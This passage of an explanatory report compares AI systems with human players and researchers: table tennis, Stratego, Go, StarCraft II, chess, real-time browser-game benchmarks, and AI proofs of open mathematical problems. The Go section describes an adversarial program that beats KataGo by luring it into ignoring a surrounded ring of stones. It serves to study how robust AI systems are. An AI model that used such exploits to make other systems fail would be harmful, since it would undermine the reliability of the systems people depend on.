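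Another reason for caution about these wins is that the players had little or no experience of Ace. Only Shiomi had a second session, and lost every match in it. Hirano said she normally finds a human opponent's weaknesses by reading their psychology, and that this didn't work on a robot that reset after a mistake. A player with a month to practise against it might find other kinds of weakness.

### Stratego, where nobody has to hurry

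Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Each piece's rank stays hidden until the piece meets an enemy piece. The players take turns, so fast reactions give no advantage.

Stratego's hidden pieces made it unusually hard for computers. An opponent in Texas hold'em poker can hold 1,326 different hands, whereas the pieces in Stratego can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. DeepMind's program DeepNash had reached human expert level by 2022, according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, but the best human players were still better. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, the program that surpassed them. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

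Ataraxos learned by playing 163 million games against itself. When information is hidden, self-play can get stuck in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that usually plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again, and it can repeat this forever without improving. The researchers damped the cycle by penalising the program for straying too far from random play and by limiting how much its strategy could change in one update. Early in training they used a strong penalty and large updates, then reduced both together.

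During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

1. A network trained on its own games guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and the program draws many possible arrangements from those guesses.
2. For each move it is considering, it plays the game forward from these arrangements, using its own strategy for both sides.
3. It averages its estimates of who is winning at the end of these trial runs.
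4. It raises the probability of the moves that did well and picks one at random according to the new probabilities, so that it stays hard to predict.

Ataraxos's main opponent was Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch ones. They played 20 games over three weeks. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that the program's strategy would not change, so he could look for a flaw between games and exploit it. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. If the two had been equally strong, the program would have had a 17 in 65,536 chance, or about 0.03%, of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. This calculation treats the games as independent, which they weren't quite, since Niemeijer was adapting. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

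This is the clearest result of its kind. The opponent was probably the best player ever and had money at stake and plenty of time to prepare. The margin was far larger than top players achieve against each other.

Ataraxos's computing speed surely contributed to its win, though its reaction time can't explain it. Each player had 15 minutes for the game plus three extra seconds per move, so in a game of 200 moves a side, a person would have an average of 7.5 seconds per move. Time pressure may have caused some of Niemeijer's mistakes. Ataraxos took about 1.26 seconds per move, and in that time it ran 1,000 trial games up to 40 moves deep, or as many as 40,000 simulated moves. Sokota and colleagues found that running more and deeper trial games made it stronger.

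### Go programs that lose to bad Go

Go programs have been stronger than the best human players for about a decade. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi within 24 hours. Anyone can now download KataGo, a Go program of comparable strength.

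Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to find weaknesses in KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by provoking serious blunders, without playing Go well itself. In the best-known version of the attack, the program lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

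The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and consistently beat these programs without a computer's help. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) mentions Go positions with which a player can easily beat a strong program but would lose to a relative newcomer.

The usual way of ranking players fails here. The Elo system, which chess and Go both use, gives each player a single number and predicts that a player who is d points ahead will score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. That would put the attacker about 600 points above a program that is better than every human professional, even though the attacker plays Go badly. A single number therefore can't describe strength in Go, and a result against one opponent carries over to others only if they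 play in roughly the same way.

Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had been trained on the attack and found that the core weakness remained. This is probably because KataGo learns by playing against itself, and competent players almost never produce the shapes that the attack relies on. Adding some examples of the attack teaches it to handle those examples, but not necessarily to understand when a ring of stones is in danger.

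KataGo still seems superhuman at normal Go, although a person who knows the right strategy can beat it repeatedly. Any professional who plays normally against it will lose, and it took a specially trained program to find the winning strategy. But people who lose the same way three times in a row usually change what they are doing, and a program with fixed weights can't. Ordinary matches mainly test whether a program is better than people on average, which is a different property from being safe against someone looking for a weakness.

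The discovery also changes how to interpret the Stratego result. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for a weakness in Ataraxos, while a program can play a vast number of games against its target. Niemeijer's failure to find a weakness is evidence against an obvious one, but very weak evidence against a strange one.

### Beyond the rules of the match

Small changes to a contest can take away a winner's advantage. On the same weekend in Abu Dhabi, the Delft drone raced three other autonomous drones at once, with no way of detecting them. Though much faster than the slowest drones, it flew into another team's machine while lapping it and finished third. Its vision also depends on the gates being rectangular, while human pilots, as Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge, can adapt to a new shape with no training. Ace's fast reactions depend on cameras mounted all around the court.

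The training methods can be used much more widely than the systems they produce. The Stratego team used the same techniques to build a program for Barrage, a shorter version of the game, and it won all four 50-game series against three of the top four human players. The team also used them to beat the best existing programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu* and set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Each game still needed its own training. Sokota and colleagues think the approach could work for many strategic problems if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Building one is hard. Sony had to keep correcting its simulator with data from real matches, and a company or a government is far harder to simulate than a ball bouncing on a table.

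Matches also provide little evidence about what a system would try to do if it had a choice, because the rules set its goal in advance. Developers who train a program by self-play can reward winning. Sony couldn't do this for the version of Ace described in the *Nature* paper, because nobody had a good enough model of how a human opponent would respond. Sony rewarded good returns instead, and the robot, trained on single shots, won matches against elite players. This substitute works well in table tennis because a player who keeps returning the ball tends to win. It is much harder to tell whether a convenient substitute matches what people want when an agent does open-ended work, and a win at table tennis or Stratego doesn't help answer that question.

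## Experiments that limit or remove the speed advantage

To find out how much of a machine's success comes from speed, researchers have measured how its results change when they slow it down, take away its thinking time, or stop the clock while it thinks.

### AlphaStar's first ten wins

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and fight with armies of many units, all in real time. The usual measure of a player's speed is *actions per minute* (APM), which counts commands such as selecting a unit or ordering an attack. Speed matters most in battle, where a player with the weaker army can often win by controlling each unit better.

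In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, although TLO was not playing his usual faction. DeepMind said that AlphaStar had played at roughly human speed, and the headline figures seemed consistent with that. In its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. In their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa reached 615.

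*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes what those actions were. MaNa's peak came early in the game and consisted mostly of switching back and forth between two selections without giving any orders. Another top player, Serral, reached 600 actions per minute (APM) partly by repeating one command, which a player can do by holding down a key. Korzekwa also played two games against the built-in computer opponent and did about equally well in both, although a lot of pointless clicking in one raised his average from 50 APM to 130. AlphaStar's peaks, by contrast, came in battle, and it wasted none of its commands.

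Korzekwa then measured peak actions per minute (APM) over five-second periods in 15 games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but in combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350. He found no clear case of a person exceeding 450 in combat once he discounted repeated clicks and orders to the player's base. AlphaStar's peak was nearly 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and six times it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds.

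A match average can hide a short burst of speed. A player who makes 100 actions a minute for nine minutes and 500 in the tenth averages only 140, but the tenth minute may decide the game.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed. His measurements were rough, since he judged by eye which moments counted as combat and his software mistimed some events by a few seconds, but the gap between 350 and 500 is large. AlphaStar also had perfect accuracy, because it sent commands straight to the game instead of using a mouse. It could see everything its units could see at once, while a person sees one screenful of the map at a time.

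### Tighter limits

In January 2019 MaNa played a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. MaNa won by finding a tactic that the program handled badly.

One game can't establish that the earlier wins had depended on seeing the whole map. The new version had only half as much training as the agents that had beaten MaNa, and in DeepMind's internal games, agents with that little training had lost to those stronger ones 94% of the time. MaNa had also had five games to learn how AlphaStar played, and the earlier agents may have had the same weakness as the new version.

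Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) later measured the effect of the camera restriction separately in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Against a strong built-in opponent, agents trained to imitate human games won 96% of games without the restriction and 87% with it. That drop is too small to explain a collapse in performance.

The final AlphaStar used the camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It needed about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it had to decide in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice a surprise. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that one of these actions can register as up to three on the game's own counter, so the cap still allowed almost 800 actions per minute by that count. AlphaStar's average rate was far lower than that with every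 faction. With Terran, one of the three factions, it averaged 183 effective actions per minute, compared with 174 for people. In the fastest 0.1% of moments, it reached 487 and people reached 671.

This version played anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players. Its best rating with any faction was 6,275, slightly below TLO's 6,336. The restricted AlphaStar reached this level mostly with moves that a person could physically make. But there is no good evidence that it was better than top professionals, whom the faster version had beaten ten times out of ten. TLO said its control no longer felt superhuman, although TLO had helped set the limits and was an author of the paper.

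The two versions differed in more than speed, so Vinyals and colleagues also trained otherwise similar agents under different action limits. They rated them on a scale that implies how often one agent should beat another:

| Action limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Rating | Implied wins against the agent with AlphaStar's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 | 27% |
| 25% | 1,419 | 42% |
| 50% | 1,536 | 50% |
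| 100% | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 1,411 | 42% |
| No limit | 1,392 | 41% |

Halving the limit on the agent's speed barely affected its performance, but cutting the limit by nine tenths made the agent perform much worse. Surprisingly, agents allowed to act faster than the original limit also did worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training perfecting the control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, extra speed can narrow what an agent learns, because an agent that can win fights through fast control has less reason to learn anything else. The experiment used one map, one faction and shortened training, and the opponents were other programs, so it doesn't show how the agent with no speed limit would have done against people.

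### Chess without looking ahead

Speed helps chess programs by letting them examine more positions before each move, not by letting them react faster. A modern program such as AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure that uses the network to explore thousands of possible continuations. Without the search, the network chooses a move with little or no looking ahead.

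In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, evaluate 15.3 billion possible moves, and trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the results. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score. In blitz games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

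Against other programs on the same site, the network rated only 2299. Ratings compare players within a group of opponents, and people and programs form rather different groups. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes this problem and says only that such networks play at up to human master strength. Ruoss and colleagues removed the network's thinking time, but its human opponents had little time to think, because blitz allows them just a few minutes for the whole game. The result therefore doesn't show how the network would do against a grandmaster with two hours on the clock.

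They also held a tournament among programs, including two well-known networks with and without search. Without search, a network played the move that led to the position it rated highest.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

Gaps of this size mean that the searching version would score about 93% or 94% against its own network playing without search.

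More recent results are similar. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less on a single consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points, so returns diminish. Networks have also improved at playing without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network as grandmaster-level from a single pass through the network, but the paper's own match, a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, was much too easy a test to establish that.

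A chess program can beat nearly everyone without time to search, but it needs search to reach its full superhuman strength. Even the network that plays without search depends heavily on fast computers, because it learned from evaluations that Stockfish had already produced by searching. Those evaluations would have taken about 8,864 days, or 24 years, on a single processor.

### General models against a running clock

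A general model usually writes out some reasoning, token by token, before it acts, and this takes seconds. Many game benchmarks hide the delay by freezing the game until the model has answered. (Nothing much happens during the delay in most office and research work either, so completion times there are a different matter.)

In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on the same games with the clock paused and with it running. Their benchmark, AFK-Bench (short for "away from keyboard"), has 120 browser games. In 40 of them, such as shooters, a player who does nothing soon loses. In another 40, the game world keeps moving but doing nothing is harmless. The last 40 are turn-based. An agent gets up to 100 calls to its model and 2,000 seconds of game time, and it can try again after losing.

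The researchers began with VISTA, the best *harness* for this sort of game. A harness is the software around a model that controls what input it gets, what it keeps in memory and how its answers become actions. VISTA had raised one model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games from about 41 to a perfect 100, but those games don't advance until the player makes a move.

With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the median model call took 6.1 seconds, and one call in ten took more than 18. VISTA allows one action per call, so each action typically responds to a picture that is about six seconds old, and in a fast game a distant bullet may have hit the ship by then. The agent also makes only about ten actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 270. Better vision or memory doesn't help much with the delay or the low action rate, and VISTA did no better in real time than a plain harness without its special tools.

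On GameWorld, an existing set of 170 tasks in browser games, VISTA with GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 84.1% of the time with the clock paused and 42.9% with it running. With Claude Opus 5.5, its success rate fell from 67.1% to 41.2%. The model, games and harness were the same in both conditions, so this is unusually clean evidence that a general model can lose about half of its successes because it is slow. The true loss may be larger, because random play or doing nothing can complete 34 of the 170 tasks.

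Zhao and colleagues didn't test human players, so their results show how much a model loses by being slow, but not whether a typical person would beat it.

A slow model can still win. *OmniGameArena* (2026) ran contests between models and counted their thinking time against the game clock, which cut the number of actions per game from about 42 to about 18. GPT-5.5 had the best average win rate even though it was by far the slowest model, taking around 16 seconds per decision compared with four to seven for the others. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found cases where speed did win. It gave models of different sizes the same amount of time to play text adventures. When the game replied instantly, a model with 8 billion weights could beat one with 32 billion because it made more moves. When each reply took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves and the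 largest one came first. The smallest models did badly despite being fast.

### Slow even when thinking is free

*Speedrunners* compete to finish a video game in the shortest possible time. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents the same challenge in nine games. It measures time in game frames, so the time an agent spends thinking between moves doesn't count. A slow result therefore reflects a poor route or clumsy movement, not how fast the model writes.

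Among models from the summer of 2026, the best agent still took more than twice as long as the human world record on average. When agents played Pokémon live from screenshots, Claude Opus 5 won its first badge in 160,021 frames, or 44 minutes at 60 frames a second. The record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol took seven times as long as the record, and Grok 4.6 took nearly twelve times as long. World records are a very demanding baseline because players have spent decades finding shortcuts in some of these games. An ordinary player might well take longer than Opus 5 did.

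Agents did much better on short levels when they could practise. In one version of the test, the agent edits a complete list of button presses and replays it. On a level of SuperTux, a free game similar to Super Mario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from a slow run of 9,498 frames. When it could submit only one attempt per turn for 200 turns, it barely improved, to 9,428. When it could try up to 200 candidates per turn, it got down to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the world record. GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record on a level of Super Mario Land, but needed 220,000 attempts over about 114 hours. These agents found fast runs only after extensive trial and error, which is possible because replaying a short level takes little computation.

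### Handing the game to a fast program

AutoPILOT is Zhao and colleagues' own harness, and it deals with slow thinking by letting the model do more with each call. The model can still send a single action, but it has two other options:

- It can send a *macro*, a fixed list of actions that a separate program carries out without looking at the screen.
- It can write a *controller*, a short piece of Python code that repeatedly reads the screen, decides what to do and acts, for up to two minutes.

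In the shooter Praxis Fighter X, VISTA's ship kept exploding while the model was thinking. With AutoPILOT, GPT-6.1 Sol lost three times in the first 44 seconds while writing a controller. The controller found the ship and the bullets by their colours, steered away from any bullet that came close, and kept firing. It won 42 seconds later, and the whole episode took six model calls.

The results with GPT-6.1 Sol on all 120 games were as follows:

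| Type of game | VISTA, paused | VISTA, running | AutoPILOT, paused | AutoPILOT, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing loses | 56.7% | 16.7% | 73.3% | 62.5% |
| Doing nothing is harmless | 55.8% | 37.5% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Turn-based | 55.8% | 60.8% | 82.5% | 83.3% |

Neither harness did worse in the turn-based games when the clock was running, which is what one would expect if delay caused the losses elsewhere.

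AutoPILOT was also ahead with the clock paused, so some of its lead was not due to reaction time. VISTA uses one call per action, and it ran out of its 100 calls in 208 of its 222 real-time failures. GameWorld gives a better estimate of how much delegation helps with speed, because its tasks are short enough that VISTA rarely ran out. The two harnesses were about equal there with the clock paused, at 84.1% and 82.9%. With the clock running, VISTA fell to 42.9% while AutoPILOT scored 80.0%, so delegation recovered nearly all of the loss.

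These controllers typically took 0.41 seconds per step, or about 146 actions a minute, which is well below the rate of a StarCraft professional. When Zhao and colleagues stopped the controllers from seeing the screen while they ran, so that the model had to plan the timing in advance, the agent still won 78 of the 120 games, compared with 83 for the full version. Most of the benefit came from no longer waiting for the model between actions.

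The method also depends on repeated attempts. In the games where doing nothing loses, AutoPILOT won only 11.7% of the time without a restart, compared with 8.3% for VISTA. With up to 20 restarts, it won 54.2% of the time. An agent that can lose without serious consequences and then rewrite its code does well in these games, but many real situations allow only one attempt. Code that recognises a ship by its colour would also be less reliable in a cluttered three-dimensional scene.

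A faster model might seem to make delegation unnecessary. To test this, Zhao and colleagues froze each game while the model wrote and then ran the clock forward by the time the writing would have taken at a chosen speed. At 10 tokens a second, for example, an answer of 600 tokens costs a minute, and at 100 it costs six seconds. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses a similar clock, so that a result doesn't depend on how busy a company's servers happen to be. AutoPILOT's success on the 80 games that aren't turn-based was:

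| Tokens per second | GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | Claude Opus 5.5, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| 25 | 56.3% | 42.5% |
| 50 | 61.3% | 46.3% |
| 100 | 63.8% | 58.8% |
| 200 | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| Clock paused | 66.3% | 63.8% |

The gains level off above about 100 tokens a second. Opus's last increase, from 58.8% to 62.5%, is a difference of three games. Opus gained more from speed because it wrote about twice as many tokens per call. A working controller plays at the same pace however slowly the model writes, so a faster model only gets it started sooner.

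An agent that needs a new call for every action would still gain a lot from a faster model. VISTA, which works this way, reached only 38.8% at 200 tokens a second, compared with 57.5% with the clock paused.

Narrow controllers are often faster than people, as with Ace's 20-millisecond reactions, while a general model that thinks before every action is far slower. But the general model can write itself a faster controller in under a minute, so its own response time is a poor guide to how fast the whole system can act. Once the controller is running, the model mostly stops monitoring the game. In one set of runs, a controller played alone for 55.5% of the game time and played while the model was thinking for only 1.5%. About three quarters of the lost attempts happened while a controller was playing alone, and the model detected them only when it next regained control.

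## Open problems in mathematics that AI has solved

A general model's slow thinking matters much less in mathematics than in a video game, because the problem doesn't change while the model works. Researchers also don't need to recruit people for comparison. If specialists have tried and failed for decades to solve a problem, a model that solves it correctly has done better on that problem than anyone before it.

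In 2026 AI systems produced hundreds of solutions to open mathematical problems, a sudden change from the year before. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That September an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. These contest problems were hard, but their setters already knew the answers. The same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help researchers who were stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). By August 2026 Aaronson (2026) had noted that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems.

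### Why mathematics suits training

Computers can check many mathematical answers automatically, so developers can reward success without asking a person to judge each attempt. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and four reach the right answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make reasoning like that in the four more likely. This is reinforcement learning, the method that trained the Delft drone, applied to written reasoning. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were early models trained this way. The same approach works for programming, where the computer checks an answer by running the code.

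A checker that tests only the final answer can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Proof assistants avoid this, and the most popular is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can confirm each step follows from earlier ones. An AI system can also check each intermediate result separately, so that an early mistake doesn't carry through a long argument.

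Most work has no such checker. A person needs several minutes to judge an essay or a business plan, and may prefer one that merely sounds confident. But in mathematics, as in Go, the reward can match what people want almost exactly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including AI research.

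### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers can. The most famous example is factoring large numbers, which Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm does by exploiting a hidden repeating pattern. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, concerns random data, which almost never contains such a pattern.

Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, compares the data to a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. An ordinary computer opens one box at a time. A quantum computer can interact with several at once, though it doesn't learn everything inside them. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can answer yes-or-no questions about most random rows without needing exponentially more looks than a quantum computer.

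Aaronson and Andris Ambainis turned this into a question about polynomials. When a quantum computer takes T looks at the data, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, and no term multiplies more than 2T bits together. A small example comes from *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI):

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

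The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in f when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. x₁ and x₂ each have an influence of 0.02, because flipping either one changes f only when the other is 1. Reading x₄ alone is enough to tell whether the chance of a yes is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6.

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, however many bits there are, there is always one whose influence is at least some fixed power of v/d. Here v is the variance of the polynomial and d is its degree (the most bits that any term multiplies together). An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter.

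Experts had tried hard to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that some specialists and graduate students built whole research programmes around it. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019 but retracted it because of an apparently fatal flaw (Aaronson, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*).

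PSI's research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of the run, and the proof passed Lean's checks. PSI then used the system on related problems, and during that work it improved the result twice. When the variance is constant, the proof guarantees a bit with influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶.

People contributed a great deal before and after those three days. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the project at PSI, and the proof builds on ideas from mathematicians including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Guy Blanc and three colleagues, who had proved a special case in August 2026, read the full proof and wrote a shorter explanation for experts. Aaronson does not know how much PSI's harness added to what the model could do by itself, and he thinks people would very likely have found a proof themselves given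 some more years.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

When a globe spins, nearly every point on it moves, but the axis stays where it is. Mathematicians call a line or plane that a transformation maps into itself an *invariant subspace*, and they use these subspaces to break complicated transformations into simpler pieces. Every linear transformation has one if the space has complex numbers as coordinates and a finite number of dimensions (at least two).

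The invariant subspace problem is whether the same is true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space. The transformation, or operator, must be *bounded*, meaning it can't stretch anything by more than some fixed factor. The subspace must be *closed*, meaning it contains the limit of any converging sequence of its points, and it can't be just zero or the whole space.

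Mathematicians proved that many kinds of operator have such a subspace, beginning with one large class in 1954. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without one in a more general kind of space, but the question remained open for Hilbert spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in January 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper after someone found a gap within days. In 2023 Enflo posted a paper that also argued for yes.

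On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that shows the answer is no by constructing an operator with no invariant subspace of the required kind. The construction starts with transformations of finite-dimensional spaces that turn every vector into zero when applied enough times. Claude linked copies of these transformations with small disturbances and extended them to larger and larger spaces. The resulting operators approach a limit, and the proof shows that assuming the limit has such a subspace leads to a contradiction.

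An internal research model was already working on the problem when, on 5 November, it read a construction that OpenAI had published in October for an easier version. In that version, the operator may have invariant subspaces, but none that every operator commuting with it also preserves (two operators commute if the order in which they are applied makes no difference). Claude's key change was to couple the blocks, which OpenAI's construction had kept separate. The model found the proof on 14 November, so one AI system had built on another's result within weeks. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

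Lean can guarantee that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians were asking about. In this case, the formal version obtains the operator using a slightly different kind of limit from the paper's. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check of both points. The auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checkers and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces, not the more general spaces that Enflo and Read had already dealt with. They also removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, and Lean correctly rejected the proof.

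### From single prompts to months of guidance

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sharply limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

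Alpöge contributed substantially to the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge started in an easier setting, steered the work towards one in which two ideas might combine, and says that Claude made an essential suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's large release of results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do with little help, while the Riemann proof shows what a leading mathematician and an AI system can do together.

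*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 results in that release, on 6 October. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. OpenAI also improved on the best known method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and many experts later became confident that the true limit was 2. OpenAI's October result lowered the exponent to 2.25. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that in November OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. This contradicted what prominent experts believed, as did the AI result on invariant subspaces.

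More than one laboratory has obtained such results. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, hours apart, of a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. According to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic proved the stronger bound.

In some cases, people dispute how much credit the AI systems deserve. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) argues that nobody should forget Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and his former student Luis Martínez Zoroa. Their work doesn't make the AI's part trivial, since other mathematicians could read their papers and had not solved the problem. But the system started where people had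 left off, and these successes don't show how far it would have got without that earlier work.

### How much speed mattered

The AI systems took from a few days to several months to solve these problems. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) gives 88 hours for an OpenAI solution, almost certainly the one to the Navier–Stokes problem.

| Problem | How long the AI worked | People's part in the work |
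|---|---|---|
| Aaronson-Ambainis | Complete proof on the third day | PSI built and ran the research system |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | Mathematicians had laid the groundwork |
| Invariant subspaces | At least nine days | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the proof and helped with the writing |
| Riemann hypothesis | Months | Alpöge guided the search |

Comparing PSI's three days with the 18 years the conjecture had been open overstates how much faster the system was than people. Nobody worked on the conjecture full time for 18 years, and the system began with everything people had learned in the meantime. The three days also exclude the time it took to train the model and build the research system.

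Speed helps in mathematics by making large searches practical, but the proof didn't depend on fast reactions. If the computers had been ten times slower, PSI would have waited about a month for the same proof, whereas a drone ten times slower would have lost its race.

Much of that search can happen in parallel. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose an attempt takes a day and succeeds one time in a thousand. A single copy would need nearly three years on average, while 3,000 copies would have a 95% chance of finding a proof in one day. This works only if p is above zero and the copies try different enough ideas. The proofs must also be quick to check, because otherwise someone would have to read up to 3,000 of them to find a correct one.

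An AI system's score in a programming contest can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. With the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model finished around the middle of the field. OpenAI reported in 2025 that with 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored above the gold-medal threshold.

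In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) gave GPT-5.5, a much newer model, three problems from the same olympiad and scored a single answer per run, with no feedback. Its average score was higher than the average contestant's on one problem, lower on the other two, and below the gold medallists' average on all three. The contestants had five hours for three problems and could submit up to 50 times, with results after each submission. Alarifi and Alam didn't test the model under those conditions, so their study can't show how much of the gap came from having only one try.

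The run times of the 2026 proofs are a poor measure of the computing used, since a three-day run could involve ten copies of a system or ten thousand. There is also no mathematical counterpart to the AlphaStar experiment, in which researchers varied the agent's speed limit and retrained it. Such a test might hold total computing fixed and compare one long line of thought with many short ones, to show whether these systems succeed mainly by thinking for a long time or by making many guesses.

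When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, his colleague Nick Katz found a gap while checking it, and Wiles needed until September 1994 to repair it. *Historias de la IA* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) asks whether Lean could now check AI proofs as Katz checked Wiles's. Lean did this for the Riemann hypothesis, verifying the proof within a day.

Understanding has not sped up nearly as much. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that a theorem is true long before they know why. This is tolerable in pure mathematics because an unexplained theorem has no effect until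 somebody uses it.

### Failures and the choice of problems

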